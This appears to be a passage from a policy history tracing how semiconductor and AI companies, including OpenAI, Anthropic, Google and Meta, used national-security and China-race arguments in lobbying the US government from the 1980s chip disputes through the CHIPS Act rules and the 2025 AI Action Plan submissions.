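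In March 2023, five months after new export controls on advanced chips, the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules to limit growth in China for chipmakers receiving U.S. funds. Raimondo called the whole programme "fundamentally a national security initiative" (Los Angeles Times, *Biden to limit growth in China for chipmakers getting U.S. funds*, 2023). The SIA replied that parts of the proposal were stricter than Congress had intended (Gordon and Isaacs, *SIA Urges Balanced Approach to Implementation of CHIPS Act ‘Guardrails’*, 2023). China bought about a third of all chips and had about 20 percent of the capacity for making them. The final rule, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023), shows which requests succeeded.

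| What commenters asked for | What the department decided |
|---|---|
| Freedom to work in standards bodies that have Chinese members | Agreed |
| An exemption for research within one corporate group | Agreed |
| An exemption for warranty, service and customer support | Agreed |
| An exemption for joint work on manufacturing existing products | Agreed only for work needed for assembly, testing and packaging |
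| Freedom for equipment makers to work with suppliers of chemicals and materials | Refused, because it might help China's military |
| An exemption for basic research and published information | Refused, because joint work could still improve the technology |

The department also dropped its broad definition of which affiliates the rules covered, but a company that broke them could have to return its whole award. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2023) judged the limit on expansion to be narrower but still wide-ranging. That December, the department clarified in a revision of *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* that building a new plant counted as expansion.

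### The four questions

In 1985 the companies asked for sales in Japan and an end to dumping. They asked for research money in 1987 and for factory subsidies in the years before 2022. They then asked the government to loosen the conditions on those subsidies.

The national-security argument rested on specific claims about weapons in 1987 and about Taiwan in 2022. Both times it justified having some domestic production better than it justified any particular level of spending. It did little to justify the price floors, which enriched Japanese producers and raised costs for American computer makers.

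In the 1980s, chip companies clearly asked for help before the Pentagon studied the issue. Their executives began making regular trips to Washington in the autumn of 1981, when most officials received them coolly, and the Pentagon did not commission its study until four years later. The order is harder to establish for the CHIPS Act, because concern about China was already widespread. But Intel sought the subsidies while it was also seeking to expand in Chengdu, which suggests that it did not consider production in China as dangerous as lawmakers did. It may still have believed that the United States needed more factories.

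The US government gave the companies much of what they wanted, but for different reasons each time. The trade deficit and pressure from Congress explain the 1986 agreement better than any security concern. The security argument probably mattered most for Sematech, whose subsidy came from the defence budget soon after the task force reported. In 2022 the argument helped the companies win far more money, but lawmakers who took it seriously then used it to restrict the companies' business in China.

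## What AI companies told governments from 2017 to 2024

By the time Congress passed the CHIPS Act in 2022, American technology companies had been warning officials about Chinese AI for years. The warnings drew on a plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, published in July 2017. It aimed to make China the world's "primary" leader in AI by 2030, with an industry worth $150 billion. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early study of the hardware behind AI, quotes the planners' aim to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in a new stage of international competition. The planners also admitted that China lacked high-end chips, and American officials later built a policy around that weakness.

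In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) quoted both Putin and the Chinese plan in *AGI*, a set of slides for a talk, but pointed out that several competitions were under way at once, including over researchers, business uses, emerging markets and weapons. The race argument usually treats these as a single competition.

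### The race argument before ChatGPT

In the earliest reported case of an AI developer making this argument to the US government, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace, according to the New Yorker. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the work people do. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". The account relies on recollections of private conversations, and *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, repeats it second-hand. If it is accurate, Altman made the security claim and the funding request together, to officials who were unusually well placed to check the claim. OpenAI did not get the billions from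 the government, and in 2019 it took $1 billion from Microsoft.

In April 2018, senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. His notes for the hearings included a line about how breaking up Facebook would help Chinese companies. He told the senators that Chinese internet companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat" and that if American firms could not innovate in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Like Intel with its plans for Chengdu, Facebook had also sought business in China. Two years before the hearings, Zuckerberg had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government.

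Defence contractors wanted government orders rather than lighter regulation. In July 2023, Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was far outspending the United States on AI. Transformer compares such statements with the firms' contracts, including a $249 million Pentagon deal for Scale in 2022, and with the Pentagon's AI budget request, which rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The comparison shows that the speakers had a financial interest, but not that their statements won the money, and Scale's deal came before Wang testified.

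The argument got its most official form from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress created this body in 2018. Eric Schmidt, formerly chief executive of Google, chaired it, and senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google sat on it. Its final report, in 2021, warned that without action the United States would "likely lose its leadership position in AI to China in the next decade", a passage that Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion piece hostile to the industry's lobbying, takes as the start of an openly declared arms race. The commissioners asked for:

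- more federal money for AI research;
- a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending;
- closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers;
- tighter export controls on the equipment for making chips.

In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Wired credited several officials with the key work, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission. A person's move from an advisory body into government is better evidence of influence than a similarity between two documents, though Matheny might have held the same views without the commission.

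### OpenAI's Charter and GPT-2

OpenAI's public language in these years was quite different from Altman's reported pitch. In its Charter, a page of principles published in April 2018, the company worried that the last stage of building AGI might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. It also promised to cooperate with other research and policy institutions.

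OpenAI's Charter names no country. The race it describes is between developers, and the danger is the racing itself. The later security argument did include one idea from the Charter, the belief of OpenAI's leaders that they had to work at the cutting edge of AI because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough.

OpenAI applied the Charter's caution when it released GPT-2, a model that generated text. In February 2019 it published a version about a twelfth the size of the full model and withheld the rest, citing fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers thought the danger was exaggerated and the delay was good publicity. OpenAI asked governments only to consider tracking how such technology spread and how it affected society. It proposed to protect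 internet users from anyone with bad intentions.

### What the companies asked for in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 16 May 2023, its CEO, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that government intervention "will be critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful" AI (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, Associated Press). He proposed safety standards, independent audits and a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. According to the technology newsletter Pirate Wires (2023), the scheme would ideally apply to companies like Google and OpenAI but exclude smaller, open-source developers.

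A month later, Altman (2023) was more specific in *Questions for the Record*, a set of written answers to senators. He supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future models more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". He compared the licences to those in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Under his proposal, companies might have to assess a model's risks before release and meet high security standards. He left open how to define the models it would cover.

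China was a minor part of Altman's argument. When asked how regulation might go wrong, he said it could slow American industry and let China move faster, and that it could also burden small companies. He wanted the United States to write rules first but thought only a global approach would work, and he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as a precedent.

There is reason to doubt that Altman wanted much regulation. Later that month Reuters reported his warning that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, though he soon played this down. Supporting a licence that nobody has drafted commits a company to less than accepting a written law. A licence can also protect the companies that already have one. Still, he made the offer in public and repeated it in writing, and senators could have taken it up.

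Dario Amodei's testimony to the same subcommittee on 25 July was much closer to the later security language. Amodei runs Anthropic, which he and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, warned of "extraordinarily grave threats to US national security" within two to three years. His reasoning went as follows:

1. Three things drive AI progress, and one can multiply them. Developers use two to five times as many chips each year, chip speed doubles every one to two years, and algorithms become about twice as efficient each year. Together these make for growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year.
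2. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether models could help someone misuse biology. Current models could supply some of the difficult steps that are not in textbooks, though incompletely and unreliably.
3. If the trend continued, models two to three years later might supply all the missing steps, and many more people could then carry out a large biological attack.
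4. One careful company could not prevent this, because others could build such a model, steal it or adapt an openly released one.

The third step is a forecast, and most of the case depends on it. Outsiders also had difficulty judging the evidence for the second step, because Amodei only outlined it and offered senators the details in private. Officials in the encryption dispute had asked for trust in a similar way.

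He made three requests. First, the government should secure the whole supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the trained models on companies' servers, and require strict cybersecurity of companies like his own. Second, it should make new models pass safety tests during training and before release. Third, it should pay for research on testing, preferably under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. He argued that controlling the supply chain would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies" without losing its lead. The tests might substantially slow AI development, which he thought "may be a necessary outcome".

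Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a law article against loosening AI rules for the sake of the race, groups Amodei's testimony with the industry's other uses of the race argument and reads it as favouring acceleration. That reading fits one sentence, in which Amodei justified building the technology at all by saying that giving it up would hand it to "adversaries who do not share our values". It does not fit his requests, in which he used the American lead as a reason why the country could regulate and named no adversary.

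Between the two hearings, companies also replied to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that had asked in April how to hold AI systems to account. The agency received more than 1,400 comments. OpenAI again supported registration and licences for the most capable future models. Anthropic suggested that developers confidentially register large training runs with their own government, and that outside experts attack models before release to find flaws. It also asked for guidance that antitrust law would let laboratories work together on safety, which would help the companies as well as the public. Google, unlike OpenAI, did not want a new regulator, or "Department of AI", and preferred that a body such as NIST advise the existing agencies.

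On 21 July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Document | What the companies asked for or promised | Main reason | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony and written answers, May and June | Licences from an agency, safety standards, audits | Future models may be more dangerous than tested ones | Binding |
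| Replies to the Commerce Department, June | OpenAI: licences. Anthropic: a register of training runs and outside testing. Google: existing agencies with central advice | People need grounds to trust AI systems | Binding in part |
| White House commitments, 21 July | Testing before release, protection of unreleased models from theft, labels for AI-made content | Biological and cyber misuse, fraud, bias | None |
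| Amodei's testimony, 25 July | A secure chip supply chain, compulsory tests, money for measurement | Biological and other attacks within two to three years | Binding |

The commitments included security measures but did not mention a race with China. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, praised the administration for securing the commitments, and Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) noted how much the two parties agreed on the need to regulate. Amodei told the senators they could go further by making the tests compulsory.

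Congress passed no licensing law, but in October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the most capable models to report on their training and the results of their safety tests. He relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a law for mobilising industry in the national defence, so the first binding federal duty on AI developers used a security law to impose oversight. NIST soon housed a new AI Safety Institute, much as Amodei had suggested. In March 2024 the NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, recommended that the government require independent audits of high-risk AI systems. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

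### How senators heard it

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six hearings in the subcommittee's 2023 and 2024 series, which included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She sorted passages by the beliefs about AI that they expressed. She found that industry witnesses repeatedly expressed three beliefs, which senators adopted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building a technology that carries the country's values and interests. She calls the third belief AI nationalism.

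As examples of the third belief, she cites William Dally of the chip designer Nvidia, who asked senators to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead", and Rijul Gupta, who ran a company called DeepMedia AI and warned that copying Chinese regulation would mean too much state control. She also includes Altman's plea to spare small companies and open-source developers, which has little to do with rivalry between nations. Because she did not count how often each belief came up, the study cannot show whether the race argument became more common.

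Leach's quotations suggest that at least some senators came to the hearings already worried about AI and political values, although she says that companies laid out the link between AI and American values and senators then took it up. Senator Chris Coons said in the first hearing, in May 2023, that he worried Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party. Dally and Gupta, whom she also quotes, spoke in the third and fifth hearings. Companies that later built their case on China were therefore talking to some people who already half believed it.

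### The language of 2024

Altman's public case changed most clearly in July 2024, in an opinion article for the Washington Post titled "Who will control the future of AI?" The choice, as he put it, was between AI that the United States and its allies spread around the world and AI that authoritarian governments use to extend their power. He offered no third option. He cited both Putin's remark and China's ambition to lead by 2030. Then he asked for four things:

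- better security against theft of models and data;
- large investment in data centres and power plants;
- a clear policy on exports and foreign investment in AI;
- new international bodies to set norms for the technology.

The last item recalls 2023, when Altman also cited the atomic energy agency as a model. His list no longer included the licence but now included data centres and power, which OpenAI needed to train larger models. He was asking government to help with expansion, and the security claim, once a minor part of his argument, had become central.

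Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" followed in October. Most of it is about how AI could improve medicine and help poorer countries, but one part sets out an "entente strategy", which he credited to work at RAND, a research institute with close ties to the military. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use superior military AI as pressure and offer a share of the economic benefits to countries that supported it.

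Amodei had already raised the supply chain and chips in his 2023 testimony, when he argued that a lead in AI would give America time to test its models. By 2024 his reason for wanting the lead was to give democracies the upper hand over authoritarian states. He still supported regulation, and in the same month that he made the 2024 argument, Anthropic urged governments to pass targeted rules within eighteen months.

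On 24 October, the day Biden signed a memorandum on AI and national security, OpenAI published a statement on its own approach. It wanted democracies to keep leading in AI, and described work it was doing or considering with defence and security agencies. It had loosened its rules on military use in January. In December, Altman appeared on Fox Business with a founder of the weapons maker Anduril, OpenAI's new partner, and argued that the United States "has got to lead" because its adversaries would use the technology too.

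### How much of this was new

Very little of the argument was new. Altman had reportedly cited China when asking for public money in 2017, Zuckerberg had cited it as a reason not to regulate in 2018, and the commission had set out a national strategy in 2021. In June 2023, a few weeks after Altman asked for licences, the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay opposing AI safety rules and calling Chinese dominance the greatest risk of all. Altman had already raised his worry about slowing American industry in his 2023 testimony.

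Until 2023, frontier developers mostly left national-security arguments to social media companies, defence contractors and investors. During 2024, OpenAI made national security the main public reason for its requests, which shifted from oversight towards construction. The AI Now Institute describes a similar movement across the industry, from "a sporadic talking point to an increasingly institutionalized position". In May 2025, Altman told a Senate hearing about beating China that regulation must not slow America down (Fortune, 2025).

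OpenAI's reasons for changing are harder to establish. It needed far more electricity and computing power than in 2023, and warnings about China supported a request for power plants better than warnings about dangerous models did. Chinese models had also improved considerably, so its growing concern could have been sincere. State legislators had begun to write substantive AI bills, including California's SB 1047 on the safety of large models, which OpenAI opposed in August 2024 partly on security grounds.

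The audience had changed as well. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, had ruled out support for any significant AI regulation. Andreessen claimed that policymakers in Washington who favoured regulation came round to the companies' side when he brought up China. If true, this would be the audience acceptance that securitisation requires, but Andreessen is an investor with a stake in the result, and he did not name the policymakers. Responsible Statecraft also quotes Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who covers AI policy, who reasoned that experienced lobbyists kept talking about China because it worked, though they may only have believed that it did.

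### "When the Chips are Down"

*When the Chips are Down*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, is the most direct study of these efforts. The paper, which a journal accepted in 2026, traces how technology companies and their allies used the race argument to win export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. The Transformer article, which one of the four wrote and drew largely from the paper, follows the argument from 2017 through testimony, essays, advertisements and policy documents, and presents each speaker's words alongside that speaker's investments, contracts and links to officials.

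The main finding is that two networks used the same national-security argument to support opposite policies. Under Biden, the influential group included Schmidt, Anthropic, the research centres CSET and RAND, and Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded both centres. Many in this group thought AGI might come soon and give whoever built it first a lasting advantage, so they wanted to keep advanced chips from China. Under Trump, the influential people had ties to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, to Scale AI and to the investor Peter Thiel. They wanted the world to run on American technology, which meant fewer rules at home and, for some, more chip sales abroad. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

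The paper's most useful result is that an argument cannot settle chip policy by itself if it supports both denying chips to a rival and selling them to it. This holds whatever anyone's motives are. It is harder to prove with this method that the companies shaped policy, because officials and executives who worked at the same institutions and read the same reports could have reached the same view together. The Transformer article also accepts that some advocates are sincere.

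*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer supports this with evidence about China's AI policy and funding. China's AI+ Initiative, its broadest plan for the technology, aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI). In its five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for AGI. It had made no concerted effort to concentrate the computing power that a state project to build AGI would need. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company whose leaders do talk about AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

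This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project of the kind Altman reportedly described, but weaker evidence against the simpler claim that China wants to lead in AI. Abiri, a critic of the race argument, quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies, and a senior Chinese computer scientist calling AI a commanding height in the competition between major powers. The American argument doesn't depend on AGI either. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI under Trump, dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent, but the administration still promised to win the race.

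Finally, critics worry that talk of a race with China could help cause one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that China may feel compelled to race if it believes the United States is racing, even if China is not racing now. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, saw a small example of this at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, which coincided with the release of Trump's AI Action Plan. The plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

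## The March 2025 submissions to the AI Action Plan

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Anyone could download and run it, and on several tests it came close to the best American models. A week later the chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors became less sure that good AI needed so many expensive chips.

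Three days after R1 came out, President Trump signed an executive order that made American "global AI dominance" national policy and called for an AI Action Plan within 180 days. On 6 February the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public to suggest, by 15 March, how the plan could strengthen that dominance and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from holding companies back.

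Officials had linked AI dominance to light regulation before any company replied. Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". A company that wrote about beating China and cutting rules was partly repeating the government's own framing, and OpenAI put a line from the president's order at the top of its letter. The companies' requests are therefore better evidence of what they believed than the tone of their filings.

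The law firm Mintz reported an early count of the comments in *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025). The federal office that handled the comments eventually published 10,068, according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*.

### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI's submission was 15 pages long and used the word "freedom" 22 times, by Tech Brew's (2025) count. OpenAI conceded that DeepSeek's R1 was at best equal to several American models, but treated it as a sign that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. It also called DeepSeek, which had grown out of a private hedge fund, "state-controlled", citing only Chinese laws on handing over user data as evidence.

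OpenAI first proposed that companies that cooperated voluntarily with federal testers be protected from state rules on the security of frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time. The Commerce Department would run a single "front door", through which companies could have models tested on secure premises and receive classified warnings about threats. OpenAI argued that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, so each burden would give Chinese companies an advantage. The argument had some merit, since a state can do little to a foreign developer whose model anyone can download. But the 781 state bills OpenAI cited covered anything related to AI, while the protection it wanted concerned a small class of them. California's governor had vetoed its one example, SB 1047, in September 2024.

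OpenAI's export proposal treated China as a competing seller. In its last days the Biden administration had issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers according to how freely they could buy American AI chips. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move many more countries into the top one and remove the caps on their computing power. Otherwise, it argued, China would use the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme, to push those countries towards DeepSeek and the chip maker Huawei. OpenAI also asked Washington to coordinate a worldwide ban on Huawei's AI chips. It wanted strict controls on exports to China, and suggested extending them to chips for running models at scale.

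On infrastructure, OpenAI warned that hundreds of billions of dollars would flow to Chinese-backed projects if America moved slowly. It asked for tax credits, loans, government guarantees and a law to speed up the building of power lines. It also asked for special zones where builders might get a national-security waiver from environmental review. And it wanted officials to use the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to make developers report safety tests, to give data centres priority for gas turbines and transformers. Suppliers must fill priority orders first, so another buyer, perhaps a local utility, would have to wait.

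OpenAI cited China's targets for using AI in its administration and armed forces to argue that American agencies should buy AI faster. It said federal security approval took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector. One criterion it suggested for a faster route was that a company have its own model in the top 20 of a recognised ranking, which OpenAI could meet but most software contractors could not.

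### Copyright as a matter of national security

American law allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission if they are "fair". Judges decide case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took and the effect on the market for it. AI developers train their models on vast numbers of books, articles and web pages, mostly without paying, and by 2025 many copyright owners were suing them. OpenAI's case ran as follows:

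1. Its models learn patterns from works and do not replicate them for the public, so training is fair use.
2. Fair use helps explain why America has so many AI start-ups. The European Union lets owners opt out, which makes data harder to rely on.
3. Chinese developers will use copyrighted data whatever the law says.
4. If American companies lose fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

The third step is plausible, but the fourth leaves out the possibility that OpenAI could pay for data. It already had licences from the Associated Press, Axel Springer and News Corp, among others. Without fair use, OpenAI would have faced higher costs and some refusals, but it did not estimate how much either would slow it down. In Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, Casey Newton, whose partner works at Anthropic, called it absurd to suggest that America would immediately lose if it had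 to license data. More than 400 Hollywood figures told OSTP that AI companies could negotiate licences "just as every other industry does".

The companies' better argument for fair use is practical and doesn't depend on China. Nobody can easily negotiate with millions of copyright owners, and a licensing system would favour the developers with the most money. Google complained of unpredictable and lengthy negotiations with data holders. *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation also warned against regulations that would expand copyright.

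OpenAI predicted defeat, but its formal requests were mild. It asked the government to resist foreign copyright rules, track how much data American firms could get, release more government data, and weigh in on litigation where necessary. Meta wanted Trump to declare by executive order that training was fair use, though an order would not have bound the courts.

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training in June 2025, in cases against Anthropic and Meta. Both sided with the companies on the main point, and neither based his decision on arguments about China. William Alsup held that fair use did not cover the pirated books Anthropic had kept in a permanent library, and Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had produced too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, but he thought unlicensed training would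 be illegal in many cases. He also called it ridiculous to suggest that rulings for copyright owners would stop the technology, since companies expecting large profits would find a way to pay.

### What the other companies wanted

In its reply to OSTP, Google (2025) also asked for fair use and for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Google, itself a cloud provider, objected that the diffusion rule put "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". It did not want developers to be liable when customers misuse their models. Tech Brew reported that China featured prominently in the filings of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but Google named China only twice, both times when discussing patents. It warned that foreign owners could use wrongly granted patents to block American firms, and asked the government to keep a procedure that large technology companies often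 use to challenge patents.

Google also used a security argument against domestic competitors. It urged agencies to rely less on "insecure legacy vendors" and to act against anticompetitive licensing and bundling. It did not name any company, but it had complained to the European Commission about Microsoft's licensing the year before.

Most of Meta's submission defended open-weight models such as its own Llama, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Meta argued that export controls on such models would let DeepSeek set the world's standard and spread authoritarian values. Platformer pointed out that Meta did not mention that researchers had used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military.

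In May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate Commerce Committee in *Winning the AI Race* (2025) that AI would shape how Americans "compete, prosper, and stay secure". He argued that the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely would win the race. This supported his request to remove the diffusion rule's caps while keeping its security conditions. Microsoft, like Google, sells cloud computing abroad.

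The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argued on behalf of start-ups, or "Little Tech". In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) argued that government should punish harmful uses of AI and not regulate model development, because a start-up may have no lawyer. They warned that America could otherwise surrender its lead to China. Large companies could cite the same danger to support rules that suited them, so the argument about competition with China did not settle whether policy should favour large developers or small ones.

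Anthropic (2025) was the only one of these companies to ask mainly for more government action. It wanted export controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for sale to China under the existing limits. The H20 is weaker than Nvidia's more advanced chips for the first stage of training but very good at generating text. Developers now train models partly by having them generate many answers and rewarding the good ones, so Anthropic regarded the chip as a loophole. It also wanted to lower the limit on orders that buyers in middle-tier countries could place without review, which was then 1,700 H100 chips, worth about $40 million.

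Nvidia and its customers would have borne most of the burden of these proposals, while Anthropic's Chinese competitors would have had fewer chips. But Anthropic also asked for scrutiny of its own models. It reported that its newest one was showing "concerning improvements" in tasks relevant to biological weapons, asked for federal experts to test such systems, and thought testing should become compulsory if the evidence of danger was strong enough. It also used DeepSeek to support the case for testing, writing that R1 was not yet dangerous but had answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner clearly meant harm.

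| | OpenAI | Google | a16z | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Override rules on frontier-model security for companies that cooperate | Override laws on frontier models | Federal lead on models, states to police harmful conduct | No request |
| Copyright | Protect fair use | Protect fair use and similar exceptions | Clarify that the law already allows training | No request |
| Chip exports | Top tier for more countries, strict controls on China | Lighter burden on cloud providers | Not a main request | Tighter controls, including on the H20 |
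| Open-weight models | Support them alongside closed ones | No request | Support them | Export limits on certain model weights |
| Federal testing | Voluntary, with legal protection in return | Voluntary, with results that other countries accept | Regulate uses, not development | More federal capacity, perhaps compulsory later |

The companies' vocabulary differed as well. These counts leave out web addresses.

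| Word | OpenAI, 15 pages | Google, 12 pages | Anthropic, 10 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Chinese, PRC or CCP | 36 | 2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Safety | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Risk, in any form | about 15 | 22 | 12 |

Platformer found that Meta's submission never used the word "safety." Word counts are a poor guide to what a company cared about. Anthropic used "safety" only in the names of institutes and a report, yet much of its filing concerned dangerous capabilities, which it described as threats to national security. Google used "risk" most often, partly because it complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to risks.

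### Which requests came before DeepSeek

Nearly all of OpenAI's proposals predated DeepSeek's R1. By its own account, OpenAI took them from its Economic Blueprint, published a week before R1, and updated the one on copyright. It had opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024 and issued an infrastructure plan that November. By January 2024, it had told a House of Lords committee in Britain that nobody could train leading models without copyrighted material. OpenAI based that argument on necessity and only later made rivalry with China its main support for the position.

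In March 2024, a year before the AI Action Plan submissions, Meta told the Commerce Department that leadership in open-source AI would underpin America's national-security interests (Meta 2024). Anthropic had wanted to secure the chip supply chain since 2023, and Google was already arguing against a new AI regulator that year.

Before DeepSeek's R1, the companies had to argue that China might catch up. Afterwards they could point to a Chinese product that nearly had, which was a reasonable basis for pressing harder for policies they already supported. But Meta cited R1 as a reason to release models freely, and Anthropic cited it as a reason to test any model on the open internet. R1 was evidence that the American lead was small, but it offered little evidence about which of these policies would protect that lead.

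### The Action Plan of July 2025

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. In the foreword, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national-security imperative. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery described the plan's contents as nonbinding goals in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*. Most of these goals are instructions to federal agencies, so the plan could offer companies only what the executive branch controlled.

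| Request | Who made it | What the White House did |
|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, a16z | Told agencies to weigh a state's AI rules when awarding money, but disclaimed any wish to interfere with "prudent" state laws |
| Protect training on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google, Meta, a16z | Left copyright out of the plan |
| Leave open-weight models free of controls | Meta | Left the choice to release a model to its developer, and promised support for open models |
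| Test frontier models for security risks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Gave the job to a Commerce Department centre, working with developers |
| Test Chinese models | OpenAI, Anthropic | Agreed |
| Control the H20 | Anthropic | Left it out, though it promised better enforcement and new controls on parts for chipmaking machines |
| Promote American AI abroad | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Agreed, through export packages of chips, models and software |
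| Speed up permits for data centres and power | All | Agreed, with new exemptions from environmental review and the use of federal land |
| Help to finance data centres | OpenAI | Left it out of the plan, but Trump ordered the Commerce Department the same day to offer loans, grants and purchase agreements |
| Build 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027 | Anthropic | Set no target |
| Shield developers from liability | OpenAI, Google | Left it out |
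| Use more AI in government | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Agreed, and told agencies to give suitable employees access to advanced models |

The companies got most of the requests that the executive branch could grant alone and that few of its supporters opposed. Preempting state AI laws required Congress, and the Senate had voted overwhelmingly against a moratorium on those laws three weeks before the plan's release. Fair use was a matter for the courts, and the companies' opponents included publishers and film stars. Trump said at the launch that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learned from, so he seems to have accepted their argument, though the plan did not act on it. Anthropic wanted to keep Nvidia's H20 chip out of China, but Trump agreed that month to let Nvidia resume selling it there.

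Some details suggest that officials read the filings. OpenAI had asked for tests of foreign models for "back doors or malign influence", and the White House told the Commerce Department's centre to look for "malign foreign influence" and "backdoors". Anthropic had proposed sharing threat intelligence on the model of the information centres that banks and utilities use, and the plan created one for AI. But these phrases and institutions are common among security officials, who might have used them anyway. Anthropic said that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, though a company has reason to claim credit for a policy it likes. It still asked for strict export controls and standards for disclosing how companies develop AI.

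The companies could also reach officials outside the public comment process. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz until late 2024. Support for open models went well beyond Meta. Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) found it among both companies and academic bodies.

### What research on public comments can show

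Political scientists have mostly studied comments on proposed rules. An agency publishes a draft, must consider the comments and then issues a final text, so researchers can compare the versions and read the agency's reasons. The Commerce Department's rule on CHIPS Act money left such a record, but the Action Plan did not, because OSTP published no draft and had no duty to respond to the comments. Researchers therefore can't tell from the documents alone what the plan would have contained without them.

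Even when drafts are available, the findings conflict. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. Early studies found little sign that business comments had disproportionate influence, but later studies with more data found that they did. In a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. The study concluded that agencies often cite comments to protect themselves in court. Computer analyses of large numbers of comments find at best weak links between requests and final rules.

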